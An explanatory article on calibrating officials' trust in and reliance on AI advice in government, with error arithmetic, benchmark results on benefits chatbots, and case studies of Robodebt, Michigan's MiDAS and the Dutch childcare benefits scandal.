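# Trust calibration in public-sector AI: reliability, explanations and harm to citizens

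## What does it mean to trust a government AI system to the right degree?

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to how well the system performs. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea for pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, and researchers now apply it to people who take advice from artificial intelligence (AI). In government, these people are caseworkers, police officers, judges and other officials who make or prepare public decisions, and they use AI advice on benefits, fraud checks, policing, bail and child protection. An official can harm a citizen by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice.

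Suppose a self-employed plasterer applies for income support after losing most of his work. A system compares his application with thousands of earlier ones and recommends refusal. A caseworker reads the recommendation and the file, then decides. Her trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help her get the claim right when she cannot be sure of the answer herself. Reliance is a behaviour, and she relies on the system if she acts on its output, here by refusing the claim. The system's reliability is how often its outputs are correct for a stated task and population. It might be right on 95% of claims from salaried workers and 70% of claims from the self-employed. A single figure for the whole caseload would then overstate its reliability on claims like the plasterer's. Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. A system is trustworthy in some respect if it can do what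 people count on it to do, and they may count on equal treatment or the safe handling of their data as well as on correct answers.

Advice is correct when it matches the ground truth, which for the plasterer is his entitlement under the rules. That may become clear only when a tribunal hears his appeal. The caseworker's trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. Her reliance is appropriate when she follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Following incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Trust and reliance can easily differ. A caseworker with forty files left on a Friday may follow a system she distrusts, while a colleague who trusts it may override it because her manager wants fewer refusals.

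### Origins in research on automation

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people deal with automation. Use is the operator's voluntary choice to switch it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to make bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Designers cause these false alarms when they set the trigger without considering how rarely the event they want to detect occurs. The same problem can arise in fraud checks. Where few claimants cheat, even a fairly accurate system can flag more honest people than cheats, and caseworkers who notice may start ignoring the flags.

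Their last category, abuse, occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. The operator's job becomes whatever the machine does not do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so whoever designed the job is partly responsible when an official relies on the system too much or too little.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, gives the fullest account of how trust affects people's reliance on automated systems. It includes examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.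 Lee and See treat trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about a system. That attitude shapes a person's intention to rely on the system, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in her own skill can all affect whether trust leads to reliance.

They then describe how trust can match or fail to match what a system can do. Calibration is how well the overall level of trust matches the system's capability. A caseworker who believes a system is nearly always right, when it errs on three claims in ten, trusts it too much. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If she trusts a tool that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time, her resolution is poor. Specificity has two forms. With high functional specificity, she trusts the part of the system that checks declared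 income and doubts the part that guesses who lives in the household. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops in the weeks after a change in the law, while the software still applies the old rules, and recovers after the update.

### Trust for the right reason

A caseworker can trust a system to the right degree by luck. She may trust a good system because its screen looks professional, in which case she would have trusted a bad one with the same screen. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) addresses this problem by classifying trust according to its cause. It first requires a stated "contract", the particular thing a person trusts the system to do. A system is trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

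Under this definition, an agency can test whether people's trust is warranted by measuring it, making the system better or worse, and measuring it again. Warranted trust rises or falls with the system's performance, while trust based on the interface stays the same. An agency could hardly degrade a live system for this test, since that would harm claimants, but it could use closed files. Distrust can be warranted in the same way. For example, a caseworker is better off doubting a system that keeps mishandling irregular earnings if that is why she doubts it.

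Jacovi and Miller also say that a person trusts a system only if she sees that something bad could happen and accepts that risk. Researchers therefore learn little by asking volunteers whether they "trust" a tool on a trivial task.

### Right on average, wrong in the case

Even when trust in a system as a whole is warranted, a user still needs to know what separates its correct answers from its mistakes. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is right half the time on a two-way question, which is no better than chance. If an explanation shows that the model does well on some kinds of case and badly on others, a user can make good use of the model even though its average accuracy has not changed.

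*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 298 people recruited online played staff in a university support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for every student and was right about 11 of them, or 73%. Participants accepted 73% of its predictions, so on average their reliance matched its accuracy, but their final answers were also right only 73% of the time. Because each question had two possible answers, these averages imply that a typical participant accepted about nine of the 11 correct predictions and about two of the four wrong ones. The participants were not officials and no real student depended on them, but the arithmetic would be the same in a benefits office.

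Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put the distinction formally. They define a person's reliance level as a conditional probability:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI advice | AI advice ≠ the person's own first judgement)

Cases where the person and the system agree are excluded, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person followed. Guo and colleagues compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and weighs it perfectly. Some of the shortfall, which they call reliance loss, comes from siding with the system too often or too seldom. To find the rest, they calculate the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach while siding with the system exactly as often as the person did. The gap between that score and the person's is discrimination loss, which here refers not to prejudice but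 to siding with the system on the wrong occasions.

A caseworker can therefore have no reliance loss and still refuse the wrong people. Telling her that the system is right on 80% of claims may correct how often she follows it, but it doesn't help her identify the 20% it gets wrong. That takes discernment, the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice in a particular case.

### Who relies on the system

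Like its caseworkers, the agency that bought the system relies on it, but across the whole caseload, when deciding where to use it and how many staff to keep. Average performance is the right kind of evidence for those decisions, provided it was measured on people like those the agency serves. Jacovi and Miller observe that trusting a system because of its test results means trusting the test, and a test supports that trust only if its cases resemble the ones the system will handle. A vendor's figures from a city of salaried workers are weak evidence of how the system will perform in a region of seasonal workers. If the agency relies on those figures and passes them on to its caseworkers, they will misjudge the system too.

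The plasterer is in a different position from both. Jacovi and Miller describe a loan applicant as someone who may trust a credit-scoring model, but only "if they have a choice" about its use. A benefit claimant seldom has a choice. He is exposed to the system's errors whether he trusts it or not, and he may not know that a system was involved. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) similarly argues that members of the public do not form trust in a specific, identifiable system as a professional user might. They relate to AI as something like an institution, and their trust depends on regulation that gives them some guarantee of protection. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports several studies in which trust in AI depended on trust in the institutions deploying it. In one study it covers, Finnish interviewees wanted transparency, control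 over their personal data and human involvement. These are reasonable conditions for accepting a service, but meeting them doesn't show that the service gets claims right, and a citizen with great faith in his welfare office may be badly wrong about its software.

How much each party's reliance matters depends on the official's role. In an earlier classification described by Spillner and colleagues, when AI acts as an adviser, the official combines its prediction with her own understanding of the case and makes the decision. When she acts as a supervisor, the system decides and she watches for anomalies. With full automation, no official looks at the claim before the decision takes effect, so the only reliance to calibrate is the agency's, in judging the system fit to use. An advisory system can easily become full automation without anyone at the agency noticing or choosing it, as when a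 caseworker approves every recommendation without reading it.

### Is trust the right target?

Some researchers would drop trust and have agencies focus on reliance, because citizens are harmed by what officials do. They also argue that trust is a poor guide to reliance, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. In the student-support experiment, the correlation between reported trust and the rate of accepting advice was 0.25, so differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in acceptance. Lee and See cite an even more surprising older result, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for those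 who scored low.

The philosopher Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Trust in the full sense, he says, involves the possibility of betrayal and a belief that the other party is motivated by goodwill or a sense of obligation, but AI has no motives and cannot be held responsible for what it does. He adds that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. His objection to the word "trust" doesn't apply to the thinner sense of an expectation, which implies no motives. His warning about responsibility is harder to dismiss in government. If the plasterer wrongly loses his income, his complaint is against the agency, which cannot answer it by blaming the system.

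Reliance is the thing to judge by, and a rise in trust is not in itself an improvement. But trust is one of the causes of reliance, so an agency that wants to change how its staff handle claims has to work partly through what they expect of the system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) takes this approach in experiments where the AI's behaviour changed with the user's current level of trust over 30 decisions. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that lowering trust across the board would reduce over-reliance only by reducing all reliance, including reliance on good advice. They suggest treating distrust as a separate attitude, a watchfulness that can exist alongside high trust. For example, a caseworker might follow the system on most claims and still check irregular earnings by hand.

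In a more recent criticism, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) accept that calibration suits "small-world" problems, in which the options, possible outcomes and goal are all settled. But they think researchers have stretched it to "large-world" problems, where some of these are unknown or disputed. In their example, a hiker asks a tool for the shorter path in a storm. The tool correctly identifies it, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The advice deserved trust, but the hiker had asked the wrong question. Benk and Sokol add that following advice is a form of delegation, which is only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited or turned back, just as a caseworker can ask for another bank statement before deciding. Benk and Sokol want people and AI tools to work out together what is uncertain, including what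 the goal should be.

Their paper makes an argument without reporting an experiment, and it still accepts calibration as a goal where a ground truth exists. Whether the plasterer's income fell below the legal threshold is close to a small-world question. It is much less clear how to check whether a child would be better off away from her parents, which is not a small-world question, because people may disagree about what "better off" means and no one can observe what would have happened under the other decision. A child-protection agency that reports its system as 85% accurate has usually had to measure something it can count, such as later referrals, instead of whether children were better off. Trust that matches the 85% is calibrated to that substitute. Benk and Sokol propose judging a decision by how well people structured and reached it, but they admit that this can be awkward, since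 few would call the hiker's choice a success after the head injury.

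## How do system errors and officials' reliance combine to harm citizens?

Where there is a ground truth, as there is for the plasterer's income, an agency can estimate how many people will get a wrong decision from three proportions. Let a be the system's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is correct. Let c be the share of decisions officials get right after correct advice, and w the share they get right after incorrect advice. Correct advice arrives in a proportion a of cases and officials turn a proportion c of it into correct decisions, which contributes a·c. Incorrect advice arrives in the remaining 1 − a, and officials rescue a proportion w of those cases. So:

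final accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·w

A vendor's accuracy figure is only a. The other two depend on the officials, their workload and what the screen shows them.

Suppose officials must pay or refuse 10,000 benefit claims, and that a = 0.90, c = 0.80 and w = 0.30, which are invented but plausible figures. The system gives correct advice on 9,000 claims. Officials decide 7,200 of these correctly and wrongly overrule the system on the other 1,800, which are under-reliance errors. Of the 1,000 claims with incorrect advice, officials decide 300 correctly and follow the advice on the other 700, which are over-reliance errors. Altogether 7,500 claimants get the right decision, so the agency's service is 75% accurate even though the system it bought is 90% accurate.

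| How officials respond to the advice | Correct decisions | Over-reliance errors | Under-reliance errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example (c = 0.80, w = 0.30) | 7,500 | 700 | 1,800 |
| Always follow it | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Follow a random 90% of it | 8,200 | 900 | 900 |
| Follow 90% of it, with perfect discernment | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The officials in the example have a little discernment, since they follow 80% of the correct advice and 70% of the incorrect advice, but they would make fewer errors if they always followed the system. With only two options, overruling the system is right only when the system is wrong, and it was wrong in 300 of the 2,100 cases where they overruled it. Overruling would reduce errors only if more than half of the overrides fell on incorrect advice.

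Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate how reliance limits accuracy in any two-option decision. The officials in the example follow 79% of the advice. Even if they had caught all 1,000 of the system's mistakes, they would still have overruled 1,100 correct recommendations, so their accuracy could have been 89% at most. Anyone who follows a 90%-accurate system less than 80% of the time will be less accurate than the system.

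Officials can look perfectly calibrated, following 90% of the advice from a 90%-accurate system, and still make more mistakes than the system would alone. If they choose at random which advice to follow, they get 8,200 of 10,000 cases right, 800 fewer than if they had always followed the system. The same rate of following could produce anywhere from zero to 2,000 wrong decisions, depending on which advice they overrule. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that people who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect will, on average, never be more accurate than a system that does better than chance. In the student-support experiment, following the AI at random 73% of the time would have given about 61% correct answers. The participants did better than that, but only matched the AI's accuracy.

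Another experiment produced similar results. Online participants answered law-school admission test questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants followed the advice somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

### When advice is better than no advice

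Some of the 700 over-reliance errors would have happened anyway, because a caseworker might have refused the same claims without the system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more strictly, counting only cases where a person first decided correctly and then changed the decision to match incorrect advice. A count of final decisions can't separate errors caused by the advice from errors officials would have made anyway. To find out whether advice helps, an agency has to compare officials who use the system with officials who work without it.

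Call the unaided officials' accuracy u. Advice helps if

a·c + (1 − a)·w > u

Collecting the terms in a gives a·(c − w) > u − w. If officials do better after correct advice than after incorrect advice, c − w is positive and both sides can be divided by it. The break-even accuracy is therefore:

a* = (u − w) / (c − w)

Suppose unaided officials get 70% of claims right. With c = 0.80 and w = 0.30, the break-even accuracy a* is 0.40/0.50, or 80%, and the 90%-accurate system raises their accuracy from 70% to 75%. If a more experienced team gets 78% right unaided and responds to advice in the same way, the break-even point rises to 96%, and the same system lowers the team's accuracy to 75%. If unaided accuracy is higher than c, a* is above 100%, and even a perfect system would not help officials who used it this way.

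By this formula, raising c by ten points when a = 0.90 adds nine points to final accuracy, while raising w by ten points adds only one, because incorrect advice is rare. When a = 0.60, the gains are six and four points. Training staff to be suspicious of a good system may therefore raise w but lead to fewer correct decisions overall if c also falls.

These calculations treat c and w as fixed, but they probably aren't. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work in which people over-relied on a highly skilled AI and under-relied on a less skilled one. A better system may lead officials to check less, which lowers w. The break-even point is therefore an estimate for one system and one group of staff, and the agency needs to measure it again after an upgrade. Researchers can do this by giving officials cases with known answers, with and without the system's advice. A later section describes an experiment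 that tested caseworkers this way.

### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

A single accuracy figure is especially misleading when a system screens for something rare. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 recipients, 1% of whom are committing fraud. The system catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest recipients. It produces 800 true flags and 4,950 false ones, so only about 14% of its flags are right. Its overall accuracy is still almost 95%, because it correctly leaves 94,050 honest recipients unflagged, and by the same measure a system that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.

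An investigator who hears that the system is 95% accurate and applies that figure to a flag on her desk trusts the flag far too much. When the system raises no flag, it is right 99.8% of the time, so her trust can be calibrated only if it differs between the two outputs. If investigators act on every flag, they penalise six honest people for each fraudster they catch, but if they ignore every flag, 800 frauds continue. Careful investigation helps a good deal, but even if investigators clear nine in ten of the honest people the system flags, 495 still face a wrongful penalty.

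A vendor could honestly report that 94% of the same system's flags were right if the test file had equal numbers of fraudsters and honest people. That figure is much higher only because fraud is more common in the test file. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024), a review of machine learning in public decisions, notes that public bodies often lack the technical staff to notice when the population a system meets differs from its test data. Fraud checks also become less accurate as people adapt to avoid detection.

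### What each error costs

So far every wrong decision has counted the same, but a wrongful denial can leave a household without rent money, while a wrongful payment costs the agency a sum it can sometimes recover. (Wrongful payments can harm recipients too, if the agency later demands the money back from someone who has spent it in good faith.)

Over-reliance and under-reliance can each lead to both wrongful denials and wrongful payments. If the system wrongly recommends refusing the plasterer and his caseworker agrees, he loses his income through over-reliance. He loses it through under-reliance if the system correctly recommends paying him but she overrules it because self-employed claimants strike her as evasive. Wrongful payments occur when a caseworker accepts a mistaken recommendation to pay or overrules a correct recommendation to refuse.

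The weights given to wrongful denials and wrongful payments can change which arrangement is better. Suppose that, of the system's 1,000 errors on the 10,000 claims, 800 are recommendations to refuse entitled people and 200 are recommendations to pay people who are not entitled. Always following the system then produces 800 wrongful denials and 200 wrongful payments. Suppose also that the officials catch 300 of the bad refusals and none of the bad payments, and that all 1,800 of their under-reliance errors are payments to people the system was right to refuse. The officials then produce 500 wrongful denials and 2,000 wrongful payments. If a wrongful denial is more than six times as bad as a wrongful payment, these officials do less harm at 75% accuracy than the system does at 90%. If it is less than six times as bad, always following the system does less harm.

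Statisticians can't determine how many overpayments are as harmful as one eviction. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that choosing what a system predicts is often a policy choice and should not be left to its developers alone. They cite research on the US tax authority, which audits low-income taxpayers disproportionately, partly because those audits are cheap, even though people with high incomes misreport more. When the researchers changed the target from the probability of misreporting to the amount of income misreported, the distribution of audits became much more equitable. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also note objections to putting every harm on one scale, and it's fair to doubt whether anyone can compare evictions with overpayments this way. But an agency that reports only accuracy already gives both errors equal weight.

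### Why the stakes are higher in government

An applicant wrongly turned down for a loan can try another bank, but the plasterer can't take his claim to another welfare office, and a defendant can't choose another court to set bail. Competition won't correct the error either, because a public body doesn't lose customers when it treats people badly.

An error in a system can harm more people than a caseworker's mistake because the system gives the same wrong advice to every office that uses it, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did by averaging people's income. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule harms only the people whose files she handles, and her colleagues may still apply the rule correctly.

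Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, show how consistent such errors can be. They tested language models on eligibility rules with nested exceptions, in which one condition waives a requirement unless another condition overrides the waiver. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on spacecraft certification. In the other seven, it rejected applicants who qualified. The researchers ran each of those seven cases ten more times, and the model was wrong all 70 times. A caseworker might naturally check an answer by asking again, but here that would only have made her more confident in the wrong answer. When a prompt told the model to consider each exemption separately, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but 20 wrongful approvals appeared and accuracy dropped to 65%.

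By April most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. An official whose trust was based on the March results would have had no notice that they were out of date, and an unannounced change could also make a system worse. The researchers work for Aethis, which sells a rule-based alternative, and they designed the cases to be hard. Their results are good evidence that a model can repeat an error reliably, but much weaker evidence of how often models make such errors on actual benefits law.

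Appeals are supposed to catch errors that officials miss, but they put the work on the person harmed. The plasterer has to find out why the agency refused him, collect his invoices, meet a deadline and live on something in the meantime. This is likely to be hardest for people who are ill, in debt or unsure of the language, many of whom benefits are meant to help. Even a successful appeal may not correct the error everywhere. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that errors become harder to correct when several institutions and their systems interact. For example, the welfare office might restore the plasterer's claim while the housing department's records still show that he isn't entitled.

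Many wrongful denials are never discovered. An agency can audit the claims it pays to find those it shouldn't have paid, but it has much less reason to reopen the ones it refused, so it learns about wrongful denials mainly from people who appeal. If one in ten of the 500 people wrongly denied in the example appeals, the agency hears of 50 denials, and it may conclude from its audits that its officials are too generous. Wrongful bail denials are even harder to identify, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have offended if released. Developers who train the next system on these records will lack the same information. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe how, in predictive policing, more patrols in an area can lead to more arrests there whatever the true crime rate, and the arrests then appear to confirm the prediction.

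System errors can harm people who never apply for benefits. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* gives the example of someone, perhaps newly out of work, who asks a chatbot whether $10,000 in savings rules out food assistance. A wrong answer could make an eligible person give up before speaking to an eligibility worker. She would then be missing from any count of applications, refusals or appeals.

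### How accurate current models are on benefits questions

Language models are getting better at questions like hers, but they still make many mistakes. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests them on questions about SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme, whose rules vary by state and sometimes by county. Another model plays the claimant, and the model under test can search the web and ask follow-up questions. In the original study in June, the best of the 12 models scored 68.1%. On 12 October 2026, the best score was 76.93%, by Claude Opus 5. Newer models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now.

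An agency should not use 0.77 as *a* in the formula, because the score is the share of all criteria a model meets. Policy experts wrote roughly seven criteria for a good answer to each question. An answer can lose marks for omitting a useful warning, or meet six criteria and get the one that matters wrong. The grader is also a model, and in a check on 124 criteria it agreed with the experts on 81%. It failed answers the experts had passed about twice as often as it passed answers they had failed, so the true scores may be slightly higher.

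The June results are more useful for showing where models fail. Without web search or follow-up questions, the models met only 28% of the criteria on average. Letting them hold a conversation raised this by about 24 points, while web search alone raised it by less than five. Much of a model's reliability on benefits therefore depends on whether it asks about the household before it answers, as a good caseworker does. Models did poorly when the answer depended on a local office's procedures, some recent changes in the law, or several interacting rules, such as those for deductions from self-employment income, so the plasterer's claim would be among the harder ones.

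The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the launch of the British government's own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in the government's app in May. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), its developers report that accuracy rose from 76% in their earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Their standard is strict, since assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets every standard of the government's published guidance, and many of the failures were answers that covered only part of a question. But accuracy may vary by topic. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *New GOV.UK chatbot* reports lower accuracy on tax questions, though from a much smaller test.

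An incomplete answer can also do as much damage as a false one. Tax Adviser magazine describes a question from LITRG's test about whether someone with a pension of £33,000 would have to repay a winter fuel payment. The chatbot replied that they would not. Repayment depends on total taxable income, so a pensioner who also receives rent could easily read only the first line and get an unexpected bill. No official reviews the answer before the pensioner reads it, so only her own knowledge can prevent the mistake.

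A broader test suggests that she would struggle to spot the bad answers. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) put questions based on the British government's website to 11 models, most of them now well behind the best, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 against the official guidance. Without examples to guide them, the models averaged between about 0.75 and 0.87, but their median scores were higher, between 0.86 and 0.96. Most answers were therefore close to the guidance, while a minority were much worse. The models declined to answer fewer than 1.5% of the questions, so they seldom gave users that warning that an answer might be bad.

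## What happened when agencies relied on wrong outputs?

In the examples so far, someone reads a system's output and decides whether to act on it. But an agency can also let an output take effect unless somebody objects, or give the official who reads it nothing to check it against. In this institutional over-reliance, the agency gives outputs more force than their reliability justifies, and a caseworker's own trust in the system may hardly matter. Over-reliance is individual when an official follows wrong advice that she had the means and authority to reject.

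An explanation could help with either kind, but only if it reaches someone who can recognise the error and has the power to stop it. Inquiries, auditors and courts have examined four cases closely enough to show who that might have been. These cases drew scrutiny because they went badly wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often automation fails.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared this average with the pay the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person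 to prove they had not under-reported. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment. Some of the debts went back to 2010–11.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in half a year of full-time work, then stops and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no wages. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears not to have reported A$13,000 earned while on benefits. The resulting debt is false, even though the tax record and her reports are both correct.

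When someone's earnings vary, some fortnights fall below the average, and people are most likely to need benefits in those fortnights. The errors therefore tended to go against the recipient. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the later public inquiry writes that averaging assumes stable earnings. This is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

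In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal.

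By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that the debts were inaccurate and possibly unlawful, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry. According to the same report, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, and the department, which had paused the scheme, resumed it. Tribunals hearing individual appeals also rejected averaging many times, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme still continued until after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful. The anti-corruption investigators cleared four other people and found too little admissible evidence to refer Withnell or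 Wilson for prosecution.

Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that about 526,000 people received debt notices. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government collected A$751 million from about 381,000 people, or roughly A$2,000 each on average. Some borrowed or drew on their retirement savings to pay. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving notices.

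The government cancelled the debts and repaid what it had collected, but compensation came separately and much more slowly. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a first settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. The court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) lists "fiasco in public administration" among its catchwords. SBS puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, so the A$475 million would average A$3,800 each. The administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

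Very little of this happened because caseworkers trusted the system too much. The department had moved the job of checking from its own staff to the recipients, who had to find payslips that could be several years old. Misplaced trust higher up doesn't fully explain it either, because some senior officials knew about the legal advice and kept it from people who could have acted on it. More accurate information about the scheme's reliability would not have changed those officials' minds.

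A complete and true explanation, such as "We divided your yearly pay by 26 and assumed you earned that much every fortnight", would have let a student with her payslips see the mistake at once. Still, she could contest only her own debt. Cabinet and the Ombudsman could have stopped the whole scheme, but officials withheld the important facts from them. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Publication would help because it doesn't depend on the candour of the officials running the scheme. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes.

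Robodebt applied a simple averaging rule that people had written, rather than a model learned from data. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of it as "a system of business rules". It therefore provides no evidence about how often learned models make mistakes, whether officials defer to them, or whether anyone can explain their outputs accurately. It does show that a system can be simple enough to explain in a sentence and still harm hundreds of thousands of people. If an agency used a learned model to produce the same debt letters, with the same burden of proof on recipients, they would find it harder to identify the error.

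### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide that people had committed fraud. The agency was badly short of money when it adopted MiDAS. According to the University of Michigan's science and technology policy programme (STPP, 2024), unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010.

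MiDAS began deciding fraud cases in October 2013. It compared claimants' statements to the agency with their employers' records. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a 2019 case in a federal appeals court, claimants alleged that it spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had worked for six weeks and then lost her job seemed to have been earning while she drew benefits. Robodebt made much the same mistake. The claimants also alleged that MiDAS sent out multiple-choice questionnaires and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the agency also ran the system on old claims, some from as far back as 2007. People therefore had to account for jobs they had left years before.

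A finding of fraud carried a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits, and Michigan could take the money from wages and tax refunds. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, the state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions and that it had made matters worse by imposing the penalties automatically.

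Reported error rates vary because they cover different sets of cases. The widely quoted figure of 93% applies to findings that no human had reviewed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed so far that year, from a group of about 28,000. The completed review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, and Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of them. Robert Charette's 2018 account in IEEE Spectrum is more useful because it separates the cases by whether staff were involved. He reports an error rate of 85% for the 40,195 cases the computer had decided alone and 44% for the other 22,589, in which staff had played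 some part. On those figures, about 70% of all the fraud findings were false.

The lower rate suggests that human involvement prevented some errors, but not nearly enough, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. If staff saw only the discrepancy the computer had found, and no explanation from the claimant, they may have had little reason to overrule the computer. Some of the remaining errors probably came from over-reliance by individual staff, but nobody seems to have recorded what they looked at, so the number can't be determined.

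No official's trust could have been misplaced in the cases that the computer decided alone. Michigan treated fraud flags as verdicts, although even a good system's flags are only leads to investigate. An explanation could have helped the claimant most, since she knew which weeks she had worked. Unlike an accusation of fraud, a letter saying that the agency had spread her pay over the quarter would have shown her what to dispute. A legal duty to have a person review each finding, discussed in a later section, would at least have meant that someone at the agency could read her reply.

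Claimants sued the state in 2015, and the automated findings ended that August. The agency announced refunds of $20.8 million in 2017. The state continued to fight a claim for damages until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in the summer of 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022). The state then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Only people whose money the state had first seized on or after 9 March 2015 could claim. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, this group included about 8,100 of the some 40,000 people whom the system had accused. They would receive an average of about $2,500 each before legal fees, while most of the accused would receive nothing from the settlement.

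### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards childcare and checks afterwards that they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model, trained on past applications, to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's risk indicators was whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. Parents without Dutch citizenship could still qualify if they lived in the country legally. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no information about why the model had scored those applications highly.

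The model selected parents for scrutiny, but the consequences depended mostly on how the tax authority applied the law. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs herself, or couldn't document the payment, the authority reclaimed the allowance for the entire year. A family could owe tens of thousands of euros over a missing receipt. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. Investigators stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agencies those parents used. In those cases the suspicion started with people rather than the model, so the model was not responsible for the whole scandal.

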